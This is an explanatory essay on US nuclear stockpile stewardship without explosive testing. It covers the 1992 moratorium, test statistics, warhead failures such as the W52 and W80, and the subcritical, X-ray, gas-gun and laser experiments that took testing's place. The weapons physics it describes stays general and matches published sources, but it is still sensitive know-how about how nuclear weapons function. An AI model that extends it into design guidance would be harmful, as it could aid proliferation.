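# Nuclear stockpile stewardship without explosive testing, and what it shows about simulation replacing tests

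## Nuclear tests, the 1992 moratorium and the program that followed

Stockpile stewardship is the United States program for keeping the country's nuclear warheads in service and assessing each year whether they would still work, without exploding any of them. The last American nuclear test took place on 23 September 1992. The warheads in service today were designed before that date, and some have been refurbished. The people who maintain them have had to work without nuclear tests, the only experiments that show directly whether a warhead works.

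*The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) comes close to saying that computer simulation has replaced testing, which is a common short account of the program. It describes a move from confidence based on explosive tests to "science-based validated simulation", meaning simulation whose predictions have been checked against measurements. Victor Reis oversaw the program in the 1990s and his co-authors worked for the agency that runs it now, so their claim that the deterrent is no weaker for the change is an assessment of their own work. Simulation may also only extend what the old tests had already taught. That may hardly matter for a warhead design that was tested in 1985, but it matters a great deal for one that has never been tested, including any that a very capable AI system might one day propose.

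### How a two-stage weapon works

A modern thermonuclear weapon has two stages, a primary and a secondary. In the primary, ordinary high explosive compresses a piece of fissile metal, usually plutonium, called the pit. The metal becomes dense enough to sustain a chain reaction, where each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Many primaries also use boosting, in which the fission heats a small amount of gas, made of heavy forms of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse and release a burst of neutrons that splits more of the metal. The primary then emits X-rays, which a casing traps inside the weapon. Their energy compresses and sets off the secondary, where thermonuclear reactions take place.

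Each step sets the starting conditions for the next. A change in the surface of ageing plutonium, for example, might disturb boosting, and a primary that boosts poorly might not set off the secondary. This is why the people responsible for old warheads worry about small flaws.

Engineers can test nearly all of the roughly 4,000 parts in a typical weapon without a nuclear explosion, according to *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, an Arms Control Association article from about 1997. They fire detonators and run batteries and fuzes. They can also drop a bomb or launch a missile with an inert warhead, so that every step happens as it would in war until the high explosive would go off. They cannot test the nuclear package from start to finish, because doing so would set off a nuclear explosion.

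Experimenters have two main ways around this. They can implode a full-size assembly with another metal in place of the plutonium, or they can use real plutonium but too little of it to sustain a chain reaction. Neither kind of experiment reaches the growth of the chain reaction, the boosting or the ignition of the secondary. Large lasers can now recreate some of the extreme conditions of those later steps, but only in tiny samples. Physicists call measurements of a whole device's behaviour integral data. These include its yield, which is the energy its nuclear reactions release. The United States stopped collecting integral data on complete weapons in 1992.

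### How much testing there was

An explosive test is a deliberate nuclear explosion of a device, with any nuclear yield above zero. Sources give two totals for the American tests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 1,054, of which 28 were joint tests with the United Kingdom. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* traces the other total, 1,030, to a 1994 edition of the same list. That total leaves out 24 joint tests but includes the other four, which were storage and transport tests from 1963 that the department then counted as American and now counts as joint.

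Sixty-three of the tests involved more than one detonation, which brings the number of detonations to 1,149. The department classes 890 of these as weapons-related, 100 as studies of what nuclear explosions do to military equipment, and 88 as safety experiments. A few of the safety experiments had a listed yield of zero, so they would not count as explosive tests under the definition above. The largest test, Bravo in 1954, had a yield of 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT.

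Reis and colleagues write that at the height of the Cold War the United States exploded about one device a week, which fits the 1960s. Testing had already slowed before the moratorium, from 98 tests in 1962, counting joint tests, to nine in 1990, eight in 1991 and six in 1992.

The moratorium left most routine warhead maintenance intact because that work had always been done without nuclear explosions, according to the Arms Control Association article. But designers could no longer prove a new weapon, or settle a doubt about an old one, by detonating it.

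### From a moratorium to a program

The United States had stopped testing once before, under a moratorium President Eisenhower declared in October 1958. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States did the same that month. Congress imposed the second halt through an amendment named for Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell, which became section 507 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 102-377* (1992), an act that funded energy and water projects. President George H. W. Bush signed the act reluctantly on 2 October 1992 and promised to undo the test limits the following year, according to the Arms Control Association (2025), but he lost the election a month later.

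The amendment barred all tests until 1 July 1993 and then permitted up to 15 over fiscal years 1993 to 1996, with no more than five in any one reporting period. Nearly all of these had to check warheads fitted with modern safety features, such as high explosive that is hard to set off by accident. Congress therefore expected that altering a warhead might require a test. In each period, one test could address reliability instead, if the president certified that it was vital, and one could be British. The amendment banned all tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested first.

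India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, so that ban lapsed under its own terms within two years (Congress rewrote the provision in 2013). The moratorium since then is better described as policy. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2020), a briefing for Congress, calls it voluntary, and debate continues over whether to end it.

Bill Clinton used none of the 15 tests. In *The President's Radio Address* of 3 July 1993 (Clinton 1993), he said that a review had found the arsenal safe and reliable. He acknowledged that further tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but judged that the harm would outweigh the benefit, because other countries would resume testing and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would be weakened. He extended the moratorium to September 1994 and promised to "explore other means of maintaining our confidence" in the weapons. After China tested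 later that year, he still extended the moratorium again.

Clinton gave up testing for diplomatic reasons, before the alternatives had been explored and before anyone had shown that simulation could replace tests.

Reis, then the assistant secretary of energy for defense programs, was responsible for finding those means. He chaired a small team with two members from each of the three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design the nuclear stages, and Sandia, which engineers the rest of the weapon. The team assumed that over 20 years the stockpile would fall from about 11,000 weapons to between 1,500 and 5,000 of similar types, with no new designs. It wanted to understand the nuclear explosion in enough detail to find and correct problems as those weapons aged. The laboratories would also advise the president on whether testing had to resume, and be able to carry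 out the tests if it did.

Each laboratory was to get a large new facility and a powerful computer. Livermore's facility was the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments. Los Alamos's was DARHT, a machine that takes X-ray pictures of imploding mock primaries, and Sandia's was a complex for making and studying electronics. The team put the cost at $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about what the testing program had cost. Reis and colleagues write that the new machines were also meant to show the world that the laboratories were still competent, which would itself help deterrence.

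Some people who were confident that the stockpile could last without tests thought this plan relied too heavily on new machines. The Arms Control Association article argues for putting inspection and remanufacture first, and warns that expensive facilities could draw money and talent away from upkeep. Under an approach known as custodianship, a country could replace critical parts on a fixed schedule and build each new part exactly as the old one was built. "Computation does not make a weapon work that would not otherwise have functioned", the article observes. On this view, the riskiest course is to change a material or a process in the untestable parts and rely on calculation to show that the change is harmless. This is a serious challenge to the idea that simulation replaced testing, because confidence comes from copying a design that once worked, with computers in a supporting role.

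### What zero yield means

While the program took shape, the administration argued over how complete a test ban should be. Officials had considered allowing hydronuclear experiments, in which high explosive drives a device into a very small chain reaction. The laboratories had carried out more than 40 of these during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, under a limit equal to 2 kilograms of high explosive. Their main purpose was to find out whether a weapon would stay safe if an accident set off its explosive at one point. The Independent reported in August 1995 that the Pentagon wanted a far higher limit, equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT.

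On 11 August 1995 Clinton chose a zero-yield limit on nuclear tests. Giving up the smallest experiments probably sacrificed little technically. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, had concluded that hydronuclear tests would add little to confidence in the stockpile, because keeping the yield so low meant altering the device so much that the results would reveal little about the real one.

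A zero-yield test can still split some nuclei. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* gives the working standard, which rules out any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. The dividing line is the point at which each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 fissions in a piece of plutonium lead to 900 more, those 900 to 810, and so on. The chain dies out after a total of about 10,000 fissions, which release far too little energy to notice. If every 1,000 fissions led to 1,100 instead, the number would keep growing until the device blew itself apart.

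In a subcritical experiment, high explosive compresses real plutonium, but the assembly never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that the United States has run such experiments underground in Nevada since 1997 to see how plutonium behaves under pressure, and that it considers them allowed under a test ban because they never reach such a reaction. In the first two, instruments that could have detected a fission yield equal to less than a milligram of high explosive found none.

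In *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) said that the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him stewardship could maintain the deterrent, but that he could not rule out that it would fall short. He therefore set up a yearly certification of the stockpile. If the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a weapon type they considered critical, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing.

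### The treaty and the Senate

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and Clinton signed it that day. Its first article, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion". American officials thought a formal definition would cause more trouble than it was worth and instead listed permitted activities, among them subcritical experiments and laser fusion. The treaty is still not in force, because several states that must ratify it have not done so.

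The United States is one of them. When the Senate took up the treaty in October 1999, the hearings focused on whether anyone could detect cheating and whether stewardship alone could keep the arsenal safe and reliable. Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, all former senior national security officials, wrote to the Foreign Relations Committee that nobody had made the scientific case for maintaining the stockpile over the long term without tests. They added that the program was too immature to judge. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that such scepticism was arguably justified at the time.

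On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 48 to 51 on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, short of the 67 votes needed for approval (USIS Washington File, *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1999). The vote closely followed party lines, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of the science. The United States still did not resume testing. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said that there was "no technical urgency" to do so, according to the government's International Information Programs.

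Confidence in the warheads has since come from five sources. The oldest is the record of past nuclear tests, which can be reanalysed but not added to while the moratorium lasts. Surveillance means removing warheads from the stockpile each year and opening them to look for changes. Laboratory experiments, from mock implosions to laser shots, measure separate parts of the process under controlled conditions. Computer codes combine those parts into a simulation of the whole explosion, which no permitted experiment can show. The fifth source is the judgment of the weapon designers, outside reviewers and finally laboratory directors who weigh all this evidence, though fewer and fewer of them have ever compared one of their own predictions with the result of a nuclear test.

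## What explosive tests established and what they caught

Few American nuclear tests checked whether a weapon already in service still worked. The American Physical Society noted in a 2007 newsletter that most tests were used to develop and certify new designs or to study the effects of nuclear explosions. The moratorium therefore did little to disrupt routine maintenance.

In his Arms Control Association article on weapons without testing, the physicist Richard Garwin lists the purposes of explosive tests. Designers used them to try out new ideas and develop the promising ones into weapons. They might also explode an early production unit to check that it matched the design. They fired a few weapons under marginal conditions, such as extreme cold. Safety tests checked that a weapon was "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at one point in its explosive would produce no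 significant nuclear yield. Physicists used other tests to study materials at pressures that high explosive cannot produce.

Effects tests exposed missiles, sensors and communications equipment to the radiation from a real nuclear explosion. Much of this equipment had already been tested in laboratory machines that imitate one kind of radiation at a time, but the results still often surprised the engineers. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, write that underground effects tests produced surprises in every American strategic nuclear system except the Minuteman II missile.

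A new American weapon model typically took about six nuclear tests and a French one reportedly took 22, according to Garwin, who does not explain the difference. Going by the counts in the 1987 report, the United States had fielded roughly 70 designs by then. At six tests each, those designs would account for about 420, or less than half, of the 890 detonations that the Department of Energy classes as weapons-related. The rest were presumably for studying physics, checking safety and trying ideas that never became weapons.

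The laboratories began checking stockpiled weapons with explosive tests late, and did so rarely. The National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations* (2002), part of a study of the test ban treaty, reports that they routinely ran about one "stockpile confidence test" a year in the last decade of testing. All but two of the units they exploded were newly produced, so the tests showed that the factory had built the weapon properly but revealed almost nothing about ageing. The study adds that nobody ever identified a need to explode old weapons at regular intervals, even when the law allowed it.

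### Why tests never certified a weapon

George Miller, the first author of the 1987 report, joined Livermore's weapon designers in 1972 and later directed the laboratory. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, Miller (2025) argues that the laboratories' experts, not the nuclear tests, certified each weapon, after weighing calculations, non-nuclear experiments, design margins and test results together. He says the tests were often not the most important part of that evidence.

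The test counts support his claim, odd as it sounds from a man who was responsible for more than a dozen tests. According to the 1987 report, a weapon usually went through fewer than ten nuclear tests during its development and service life combined, far too few to measure reliability.

Suppose that each copy of a weapon works with probability R, and that one copy's success has no bearing on another's. The chance that n tests in a row all succeed is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Six successes in six tests are consistent with a perfect weapon, but also with a fairly poor one that got lucky. To find what the six results support at 95% confidence, a statistician looks for the value of R at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

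R⁶ = 0.05, so R = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61

Six straight successes therefore support a claim that the weapon is at least 61% reliable, but no stronger claim. A claim of 95% reliability needs at least 59 straight successes, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

| Successes in a row, with no failures | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
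| 22 | 87% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If one test fails, the number required rises from 59 to 93. According to the 1987 report, 41 designs entered the stockpile after 1958. Proving each of them 95% reliable in this way would have taken at least 2,419 tests, more than twice as many as the United States has conducted.

The laboratories nevertheless claimed far more than 61%. According to the National Academies, they historically certified that the nuclear package in each of today's weapons would reach its specified yield with 100% certainty, provided that the parts that fire it and supply it with gas and neutrons worked. Tests alone could not justify that figure, so designers were also relying on calculation, inspection, careful manufacture and judgment decades before the moratorium made this necessary.

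The calculation also assumes that every test uses an identical copy under identical conditions. Miller writes that the laboratories almost never tested a stockpiled weapon in anything like the way the military would use it. They made compromises, sometimes extensive, to fit a device into a test, then used calculation and judgment to work out what the result meant for the real weapon. According to the National Academies, only a small fraction of the designs tested were identical to designs that entered the stockpile. On the other hand, the formula ignores what designers learned from tests of similar weapons.

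Each test also produced less information than one might expect. A nuclear weapon is optically thick, meaning that radiation from deep inside does not easily reach the instruments. Experimenters could infer the yield and some other broad features, but they rarely saw the details that would have explained why the device behaved as it did.

Explosive tests could be very good at catching mistakes, even though they were too few to establish reliability and too opaque to explain much. The formula treats failures as random, like a bad joint in one copy out of 20, and a single test has a 95% chance of missing such a defect. But a design error is present in every copy. If it shows up only in the cold, one test in the cold will find it, while 50 tests in warm weather will not. Shared failures like this are the kind that matters most to a country with thousands of copies of a few designs.

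### Wrong predictions

The best-known misprediction came from the Bravo test, whose designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one ingredient of the fuel would hardly take part in the reactions, but it took a significant part. More precise arithmetic would not have corrected the prediction, because the assumption was wrong.

Testing also exposed a failure in the W52, a warhead for an Army missile. In 1959 it was nearly ready for production when two accidents with its type of high explosive killed six people at Los Alamos. The laboratory switched to a safer explosive and, because the 1958 to 1961 testing moratorium was in force, checked the new design with mock implosions and computer calculations. Miller and colleagues write that the designers were confident enough in the result not to test the warhead as soon as the moratorium ended. It entered the stockpile in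 April 1962. When they later exploded one, it produced only a fraction of its expected yield, too little to be of military use. They redesigned it and successfully tested the new version within three months.

The W52 is the closest thing on record to a trial of whether simulation can replace tests. Experts changed an important material, calculated that the change was harmless, and put a useless warhead into service. Computers were primitive in 1960, which limits what the episode can prove about modern ones. In 1987, Miller and colleagues thought that even then no experienced designer would make the same change without a test.

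A second error affected seven weapon designs. Designers could easily calculate how fast a radioactive component would decay, but they misjudged how the decay would affect the explosion. In tests after the moratorium, an aged W45, a Navy missile warhead, and an aged B43 bomb each gave half the expected yield. The laboratories worried about some of the seven designs more than others, and they solved the problem mostly by changing maintenance procedures. If the moratorium had continued, the report argues, the military might have followed procedures that kept these weapons in service beyond their useful lives.

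The failure of the W80, the warhead for the air-launched cruise missile, is harder to blame on early ignorance. The warhead had passed nuclear tests and extensive mock implosions, including some in the cold, and the calculations showed no trouble. Just as it was ready for deployment, its designers fired a final proof test at the lowest temperature the military had specified. The primary produced a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to set off the secondary. The designers modified the warhead, and a second cold test succeeded. In 1987 they still could not reproduce the original failure in a simulation built from basic physics.

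An error like this can go unnoticed in a two-stage weapon because the secondary works as long as the primary delivers a minimum amount of energy. In an invented example, a code predicts that the primary will deliver 100 units, and the secondary needs 50. The code leaves out an effect that reduces the energy by 5 units in mild weather and 60 in severe cold. In mild weather the primary delivers 95 and the secondary works, so the designers can reasonably regard the missing 5 as noise and have little reason to suspect the code. In severe cold the primary delivers 40 and the weapon fails almost completely.

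Designers usually predicted the yield of new devices well. Miller and colleagues concede this but warn against treating it as evidence that the stockpile is reliable. For the first test of a new device, designers stayed close to familiar technology and left generous margins. Wrong predictions tended to come later, when they trimmed the device to fit a missile, added safety features, or tested it in extreme conditions. A good record of predictions within comfortable limits was therefore weak evidence of how a device would perform near those limits.

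### The 1987 count

Miller and colleagues wrote their report during a political fight over nuclear testing. Members of Congress interested in tighter limits had asked Livermore whether past warhead problems showed that tests were necessary. The laboratory had a stake in the answer, and Miller and colleagues argued against new limits. Their list of cases is still the most useful public record of those problems.

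The report names 15 designs that needed nuclear tests after deployment to identify or resolve a problem. Six were among the 16 that Livermore had put into the stockpile after 1958, and nine were among 25 from Los Alamos. That is 37% of the 41 designs, which the report rounds down to one-third. In three-quarters of these cases, the laboratories learned of the problem from a nuclear test.

Many of the problems date from around the moratorium, during which seven new designs entered the stockpile. Four of the 24 designs in the stockpile when testing resumed in late 1961 turned out to have problems that only further tests could resolve, as did half of the ten new designs deployed by 1964. Problems were less common among the 11 designs added between 1970 and 1987 than among those ten. The report counts three that needed additional tests, as well as an extensive redesign of the older B61 bomb.

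The 15 cases are a mixed group, and some of them are not really failures:

- The laboratories knowingly deployed the W79, an artillery shell, with a simpler design than the Army had asked for, and later needed a test to certify the full version.
- One Livermore warhead, which the report does not identify, raised a safety concern that a test then removed.
- Los Alamos stopped production of a new version of the B61 because safety requirements had changed, and used tests to develop a safer primary.
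- The W80 had not yet been deployed when its cold test failed.

Scientists and inspectors also found faults without explosions. During the moratorium, scientists re-examining old data realised that their safety tests of the B28 bomb had not covered the worst case. The military restricted the bomb until Los Alamos moved production to a safer design. Los Alamos could do this because it already had data from an earlier test. Inspectors found that corrosion was jamming a safety mechanism in the W47, the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. A large and growing share of those warheads would have been duds. The laboratories had fitted the mechanism because the moratorium had stopped them from developing a primary that was safe without it.

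Most problems in the stockpile never needed a nuclear test, as Miller and colleagues say. When parts in the W58, another Polaris warhead, began to corrode, designers resolved the problem with calculations and with test results from a similar case in another weapon. Miller and colleagues credit this to judgment that designers had formed over years of testing, and expected that judgment to fade within as little as three to five years if tests stopped. Their report has better evidence that the judgment mattered than that it would fade so quickly. The laboratories did lose skilled people because of the moratorium, but it lasted under three years and is a single example.

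### Ray Kidder's reply

The members of Congress had asked for the opinion of someone else at Livermore, the physicist Ray Kidder, whose own report, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons during a Low-Threshold or Comprehensive Test Ban*, came out the same month. Kidder (1987) examined 14 of the designs most often cited as proof that a test ban would ruin the stockpile. He concluded that the experience with them had "little if any relevance" to keeping the weapons of 1987 reliable. He thought the existing weapons were robust enough for factories to rebuild without a proof test.

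Kidder divided the 14 into nine cases from the 1960s and five from the 1980s. The rival report's list appears to divide the same way once its unidentified warhead is left out. The nine older cases came from the period when boosted weapons were new and the moratorium had interrupted their development. They are good evidence that fielding a new kind of weapon before testing it properly is dangerous, but much weaker evidence about a design that has already been through a full series of tests, which was the question in 1987 and has been since 1992.

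The National Academies took much the same view in a study 15 years later. They found that almost all of the problems either could be corrected without a nuclear test or involved weapons that had been tested too little during development. They also reported that every observed failure occurred within three years of a weapon's entry into the stockpile. The B61 fits this pattern only if each new version counts as a new entry, because the bomb entered service in 1968 and a test showed that it was sensitive to cold in the early 1980s.

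Miller and colleagues answered the charge of inadequate testing by arguing that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested", because nobody can test every combination of age, temperature and handling. Experts had considered each of these weapons adequately tested when it entered the stockpile. The need for a particular test is much easier to see after it has revealed a problem than before. This is a fair point, and it makes the W80 a difficult case for Kidder's side, because its designers had done nearly everything a careful team would do.

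Three of the five later cases come closest to a surprise in a mature design. One is the B61, which had a milder weakness in the cold than the W80 and led to another design change. Another is the W68, the warhead for the Poseidon submarine missile. Inspectors found that its high explosive was decomposing, so Livermore rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive it had tested during the original development. Several other materials also changed, partly because suppliers had gone out of business. A test of the rebuilt warhead gave a lower yield than the designers expected, and they could not say which change was responsible.

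The third case is the W84, the warhead for the ground-launched cruise missile, whose development Miller had managed. Engineers made several small changes between the last development models and the production version, and judged them harmless. A unit that had spent a year in the field then gave a lower yield than predicted. None of the known changes could account for the loss, separately or together. The authors concluded that some undocumented detail of manufacture mattered.

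None of these three was a dud. The laboratories judged the rebuilt W68's yield acceptable but insisted on stricter maintenance, and a second test settled the doubts about the W84. So the public record contains no clear case of a mature, fully tested American design that later turned out not to work because of an error in its nuclear design. But in some cases, experienced designers with recent test data could not fully predict the effect of small changes.

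Both camps could agree that changing weapons without testing them was dangerous. *No Serious Problems*, a 1995 review by the Los Alamos Study Group, which was critical of the weapons laboratories, argues that design changes made without proof tests had caused serious reliability problems and would cause more. The critics wanted to stop changing the weapons. Miller and colleagues doubted that this was possible, because materials vary from batch to batch and written specifications always leave something out. Their best evidence is the W68 and the W84. Their argument applies to a country that only wants to copy its old warheads as well as to one that wants new ones.

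### The B77 bomb

Miller tells a story from 1974 that shows how designers responded to a failure while testing was still routine. He had joined the group working on the secondary for a new bomb, the B77. The secondary relied on some new concepts for which the design tools were not yet adequate, and it did not perform as the group expected. Miller took over the group, which produced a completely new design, had it built, and successfully tested it at nearly full yield, all in about four months.

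He tells the story to make a point about management, crediting the speed to a shared sense of urgency, a capable factory system and people with the authority to take risks. He thinks the lack of tests has little to do with today's slow pace. He also lists "appropriate design tools" among the reasons for success, which suggests that the second design stayed closer to what the group knew how to calculate. But the group still relied on one explosive test to learn that its new concepts did not work as expected, and on another to check the replacement quickly. Without tests, the designers would have had to discover the fault with the same tools that had failed to predict it.

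Explosive tests of the W52 and the W80 exposed wrong models, which calculation could not have done by itself. The design teams had good reasons to believe their calculations. The tests could reveal the errors because a real explosion includes all the physics, even what the designers had left out or misunderstood. Running the codes again would have produced the same answer, because the same physics would have been missing from every run.

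Designers could tell from a disappointing yield that something was wrong, but finding the mistake often took much longer. In 1987 they still could not explain the results from the W68 and the W84. Miller now writes that many of the old anomalies have explanations, and he no longer thinks the United States currently needs to test. The explanations came after explosive testing stopped, from laboratory experiments and better simulations that scientists could check against the old results.

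## The experiments and inspections that took the place of tests

Since 1992 the weapons laboratories have had to study the parts of a nuclear explosion separately, through mock implosions, subcritical experiments and measurements on small samples. Inspectors also take real warheads apart to see how they are ageing.

Joseph Martz, an engineer who started at Los Alamos in the 1980s, calls nuclear testing "the world's biggest shortcut" in *Answers from underground*, an article for a Los Alamos magazine (Gibson, 2025). His reason was that designers could detonate a weapon to see if it worked without understanding all the details. The newer experiments supply many of those details, often more precisely than the old tests did, but none of them shows whether the whole weapon works.

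### Mock primaries under X-rays

At DARHT, the X-ray facility at Los Alamos, experimenters build a full-size mock primary with another metal in place of the plutonium and set off its high explosive. The metal collapses inward within microseconds. Electron accelerators produce X-ray flashes strong enough to photograph it through the blast from two directions.

The pictures show how far the metal has moved and how evenly. Designers calculate the same implosion in advance, so a mismatch between the pictures and the calculation can reveal a badly made part or a mistake in how the code models the explosive or the metal. Reis and colleagues add that the comparison also tests whether the designers can predict and explain a result.

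Pictures from two directions are enough only if the object is nearly symmetrical. One picture would be enough for a perfect sphere, because it looks the same from every side. But the warheads the laboratories most need to check are damaged ones, in which corrosion or a warped part has destroyed the symmetry. The Arms Control Association article compares imaging them to a medical CT scan, which combines many views.

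The substitute metal is a bigger limitation. It does not respond to the explosive exactly as plutonium would, and it does not sustain a chain reaction, so the experiment ends where the nuclear explosion would begin. Mock implosions had not revealed the W80's weakness in the cold. The X-ray machines of that period were cruder than DARHT, but even a better picture of the implosion cannot reveal a fault that appears only once the chain reaction has started.

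### Plutonium without a nuclear explosion

Subcritical experiments address the first of those limitations by using real plutonium. They take place in PULSE, a laboratory about 1,000 feet under the Nevada desert, in tunnels the government had prepared for nuclear tests. Experimenters put plutonium and high explosive inside a steel vessel, detonate the explosive, and then permanently seal the vessel at the end of a tunnel.

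A pair of X-ray machines called Cygnus has photographed the moving metal since 2003. The images show how the metal's density changes and whether it implodes evenly. *A critical crew* (Gibson, 2025) reports that a typical experiment has about ten measuring systems and several hundred channels of data. Modellers use the results to check how their codes treat plutonium under an explosive shock. Chris Frankle, who coordinates the instruments at Los Alamos, calls these experiments the "only source of ground truth on explosively driven plutonium" while there are no nuclear tests.

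Subcritical experiments are also rare, at little more than one a year. *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, counts 33 between 1997 and 2023. The latest published total appears to be 34, reached on 14 May 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment*.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2024), the part of the Energy Department that runs stewardship, announced that the May 2024 experiment opened a Livermore series called Nimble. ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, had reported that Livermore originally planned to fire the first shot in spring 2022. Los Alamos planned to begin its own series of five in early 2026, and the test director had been preparing for it since 2018. Redesigning and retesting the B77 took about four months, but following up an unexpected result now may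 take years.

In the first of the five Los Alamos experiments, the physicist Candace Joggerst was to try out a primary she had designed. She designs with detailed computer codes, but told Gibson that "there is no substitute for actual data".

Scientists still have questions about the last stage of an implosion. Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and the Nevada site are building a 400-foot accelerator called Scorpius to take four X-ray images of this stage in quick succession. Los Alamos expects to use Scorpius on full weapon assemblies, which would bring subcritical experiments closer to a real primary than any so far.

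In 2023 GAO put the cost of Scorpius at $1.8 billion, out of $2.5 billion to $2.6 billion for a program to improve subcritical experiments. GAO put its completion in fiscal year 2030, but by October 2025 Los Alamos was giving the date as "early 2030s". JASON's *Plutonium Aging*, a report to NNSA finished in March 2026, notes that the program is running late and urges NNSA to carry out the new experiments before fiscal year 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest.

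The same program includes a machine called Zeus, which will measure how close imploding plutonium comes to a self-sustaining reaction. Zeus will send a short burst of neutrons into the plutonium as the explosive compresses it. The neutrons will split some nuclei, releasing gamma rays that a detector can count.

Suppose that the burst causes 1,000 fissions, and that each leads on average to k more. If k stays constant and below 1, the total number of fissions is

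1,000 / (1 − k)

The total is 5,000 fissions when k is 0.8 and 10,000 when k is 0.9. Twice as many fissions produce about twice as many gamma rays, so experimenters can calculate k from the gamma-ray signal. In a real implosion k changes from moment to moment, which makes the analysis harder. The result would still be a useful check on a code, because k depends on how densely and evenly the explosive has compressed the metal. But Zeus cannot show what happens once k passes 1 and the number of fissions starts to grow.

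Besides helping to check codes, subcritical experiments exercise many of the skills the country would need to resume nuclear testing, as Reis and colleagues point out.

### Small samples in extreme conditions

Some experiments are designed without any resemblance to a weapon so that scientists can measure one property of a material well. At JASPER, in Nevada, a large gas gun fires a projectile into a small plutonium target, and instruments record how fast the shock wave travels through the metal. Crews train on a smaller gun called ShARC, which fired its 400th shot on 26 March 2026, according to the Nevada National Security Sites (2026).

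Textbook conservation laws turn such speeds into pressure and density. Call the metal's original density ρ₀, the speed of the shock U and the speed of the metal behind it u. Then, ignoring the small pressure before the impact:

pressure = ρ₀ × U × u

new density = ρ₀ × U / (U − u)

Suppose ρ₀ is 10, U is 5 and u is 1, in arbitrary units. The pressure behind the shock is then 50, and the density rises to 12.5. Each shot gives one point on the metal's equation of state, which relates its pressure to its density and energy. A code needs this relation to calculate how the metal moves. But a single shock through a small flat sample does not take the metal through the same sequence of pressures and temperatures as an implosion, so modellers have to fill in the rest with theory and other measurements.

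Gas guns and high explosive cannot produce the heat and radiation of a nuclear explosion. The laboratories study those conditions with the Z machine at Sandia, which crushes samples with enormous electric currents, and with lasers such as Omega at the University of Rochester and the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore. Experimenters measure how very hot, dense matter absorbs X-rays and how radiation pushes it, the processes by which a primary sets off a secondary. Reis and colleagues write that scientists now know the basic properties involved much more precisely than before.

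NIF can also compress plutonium itself. In late 2025 Livermore used it to study how well a warhead would withstand an enemy's missile defences, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawrence Livermore’s National Ignition Facility completes plutonium experiment* (2025). Underground effects tests used to help answer such questions.

NIF's fusion experiments are far smaller than a nuclear explosion. In its record shot, on 7 April 2025, the fuel released 8.6 megajoules (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026), about the energy of 2 kilograms of TNT. A one-kiloton nuclear explosion releases nearly 500,000 times as much. Heat and radiation escape more easily from a tiny target than from a large object, so a code that matches a laser shot may still be wrong about a weapon.

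In the Arms Control Association article, Garwin doubted that much of NIF's work would be directly relevant to the stockpile. He thought it served more to keep experts employed and skilled. The plutonium experiments since then weaken his objection, though they measure a material rather than a warhead.

### The missing sequence

| Experiment | Full size? | Real plutonium? | Self-sustaining chain reaction? | Fusion? |
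|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock implosion at DARHT | Yes | No | No | No |
| Subcritical experiment | Usually reduced | Yes | No | No |
| Gas gun shot at JASPER | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shot at NIF, Omega or Z | No | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Nuclear test of a complete two-stage weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Scientists cannot fill this gap by adding up the "yes" answers from different rows, because a small error may grow from one step of the explosion to the next. An excellent laboratory result can therefore leave a large uncertainty about the weapon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mock implosion confirms the calculated compression to within 2%. If a 2% loss of compression would weaken boosting by 10%, and this would cut the primary's output by 30%, then the output could still be 30% lower than calculated.

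Better experiments help, because halving the 2% error would roughly halve the errors it causes in later steps. But designers depend on simulation and the results of old nuclear tests to determine how strongly those steps amplify the error, because the experiments cannot measure this.

Joggerst likewise told Gibson that a weapon is "all coupled systems" and that designers have to test them together. Scorpius should let them do this for the implosion of a primary, but not for boosting or the secondary.

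### How plutonium ages

The program's clearest experimental success concerns the plutonium in the pits. When stewardship began, plutonium metal had existed for barely 50 years, and scientists knew little about how it aged. The Rocky Flats factory in Colorado, which made the pits, had closed, so either the old pits would have to last or the country would have to learn to make them again.

Plutonium slowly damages itself through radioactive decay. A decaying nucleus shoots out a helium nucleus and recoils, and both knock nearby atoms out of place. The helium then gathers in tiny bubbles. Many experts expected these bubbles to merge into larger voids, making the metal swell and weaken fairly quickly after years of looking sound. This process, called void swelling, could have caused every pit of a certain age to fail at about the same time.

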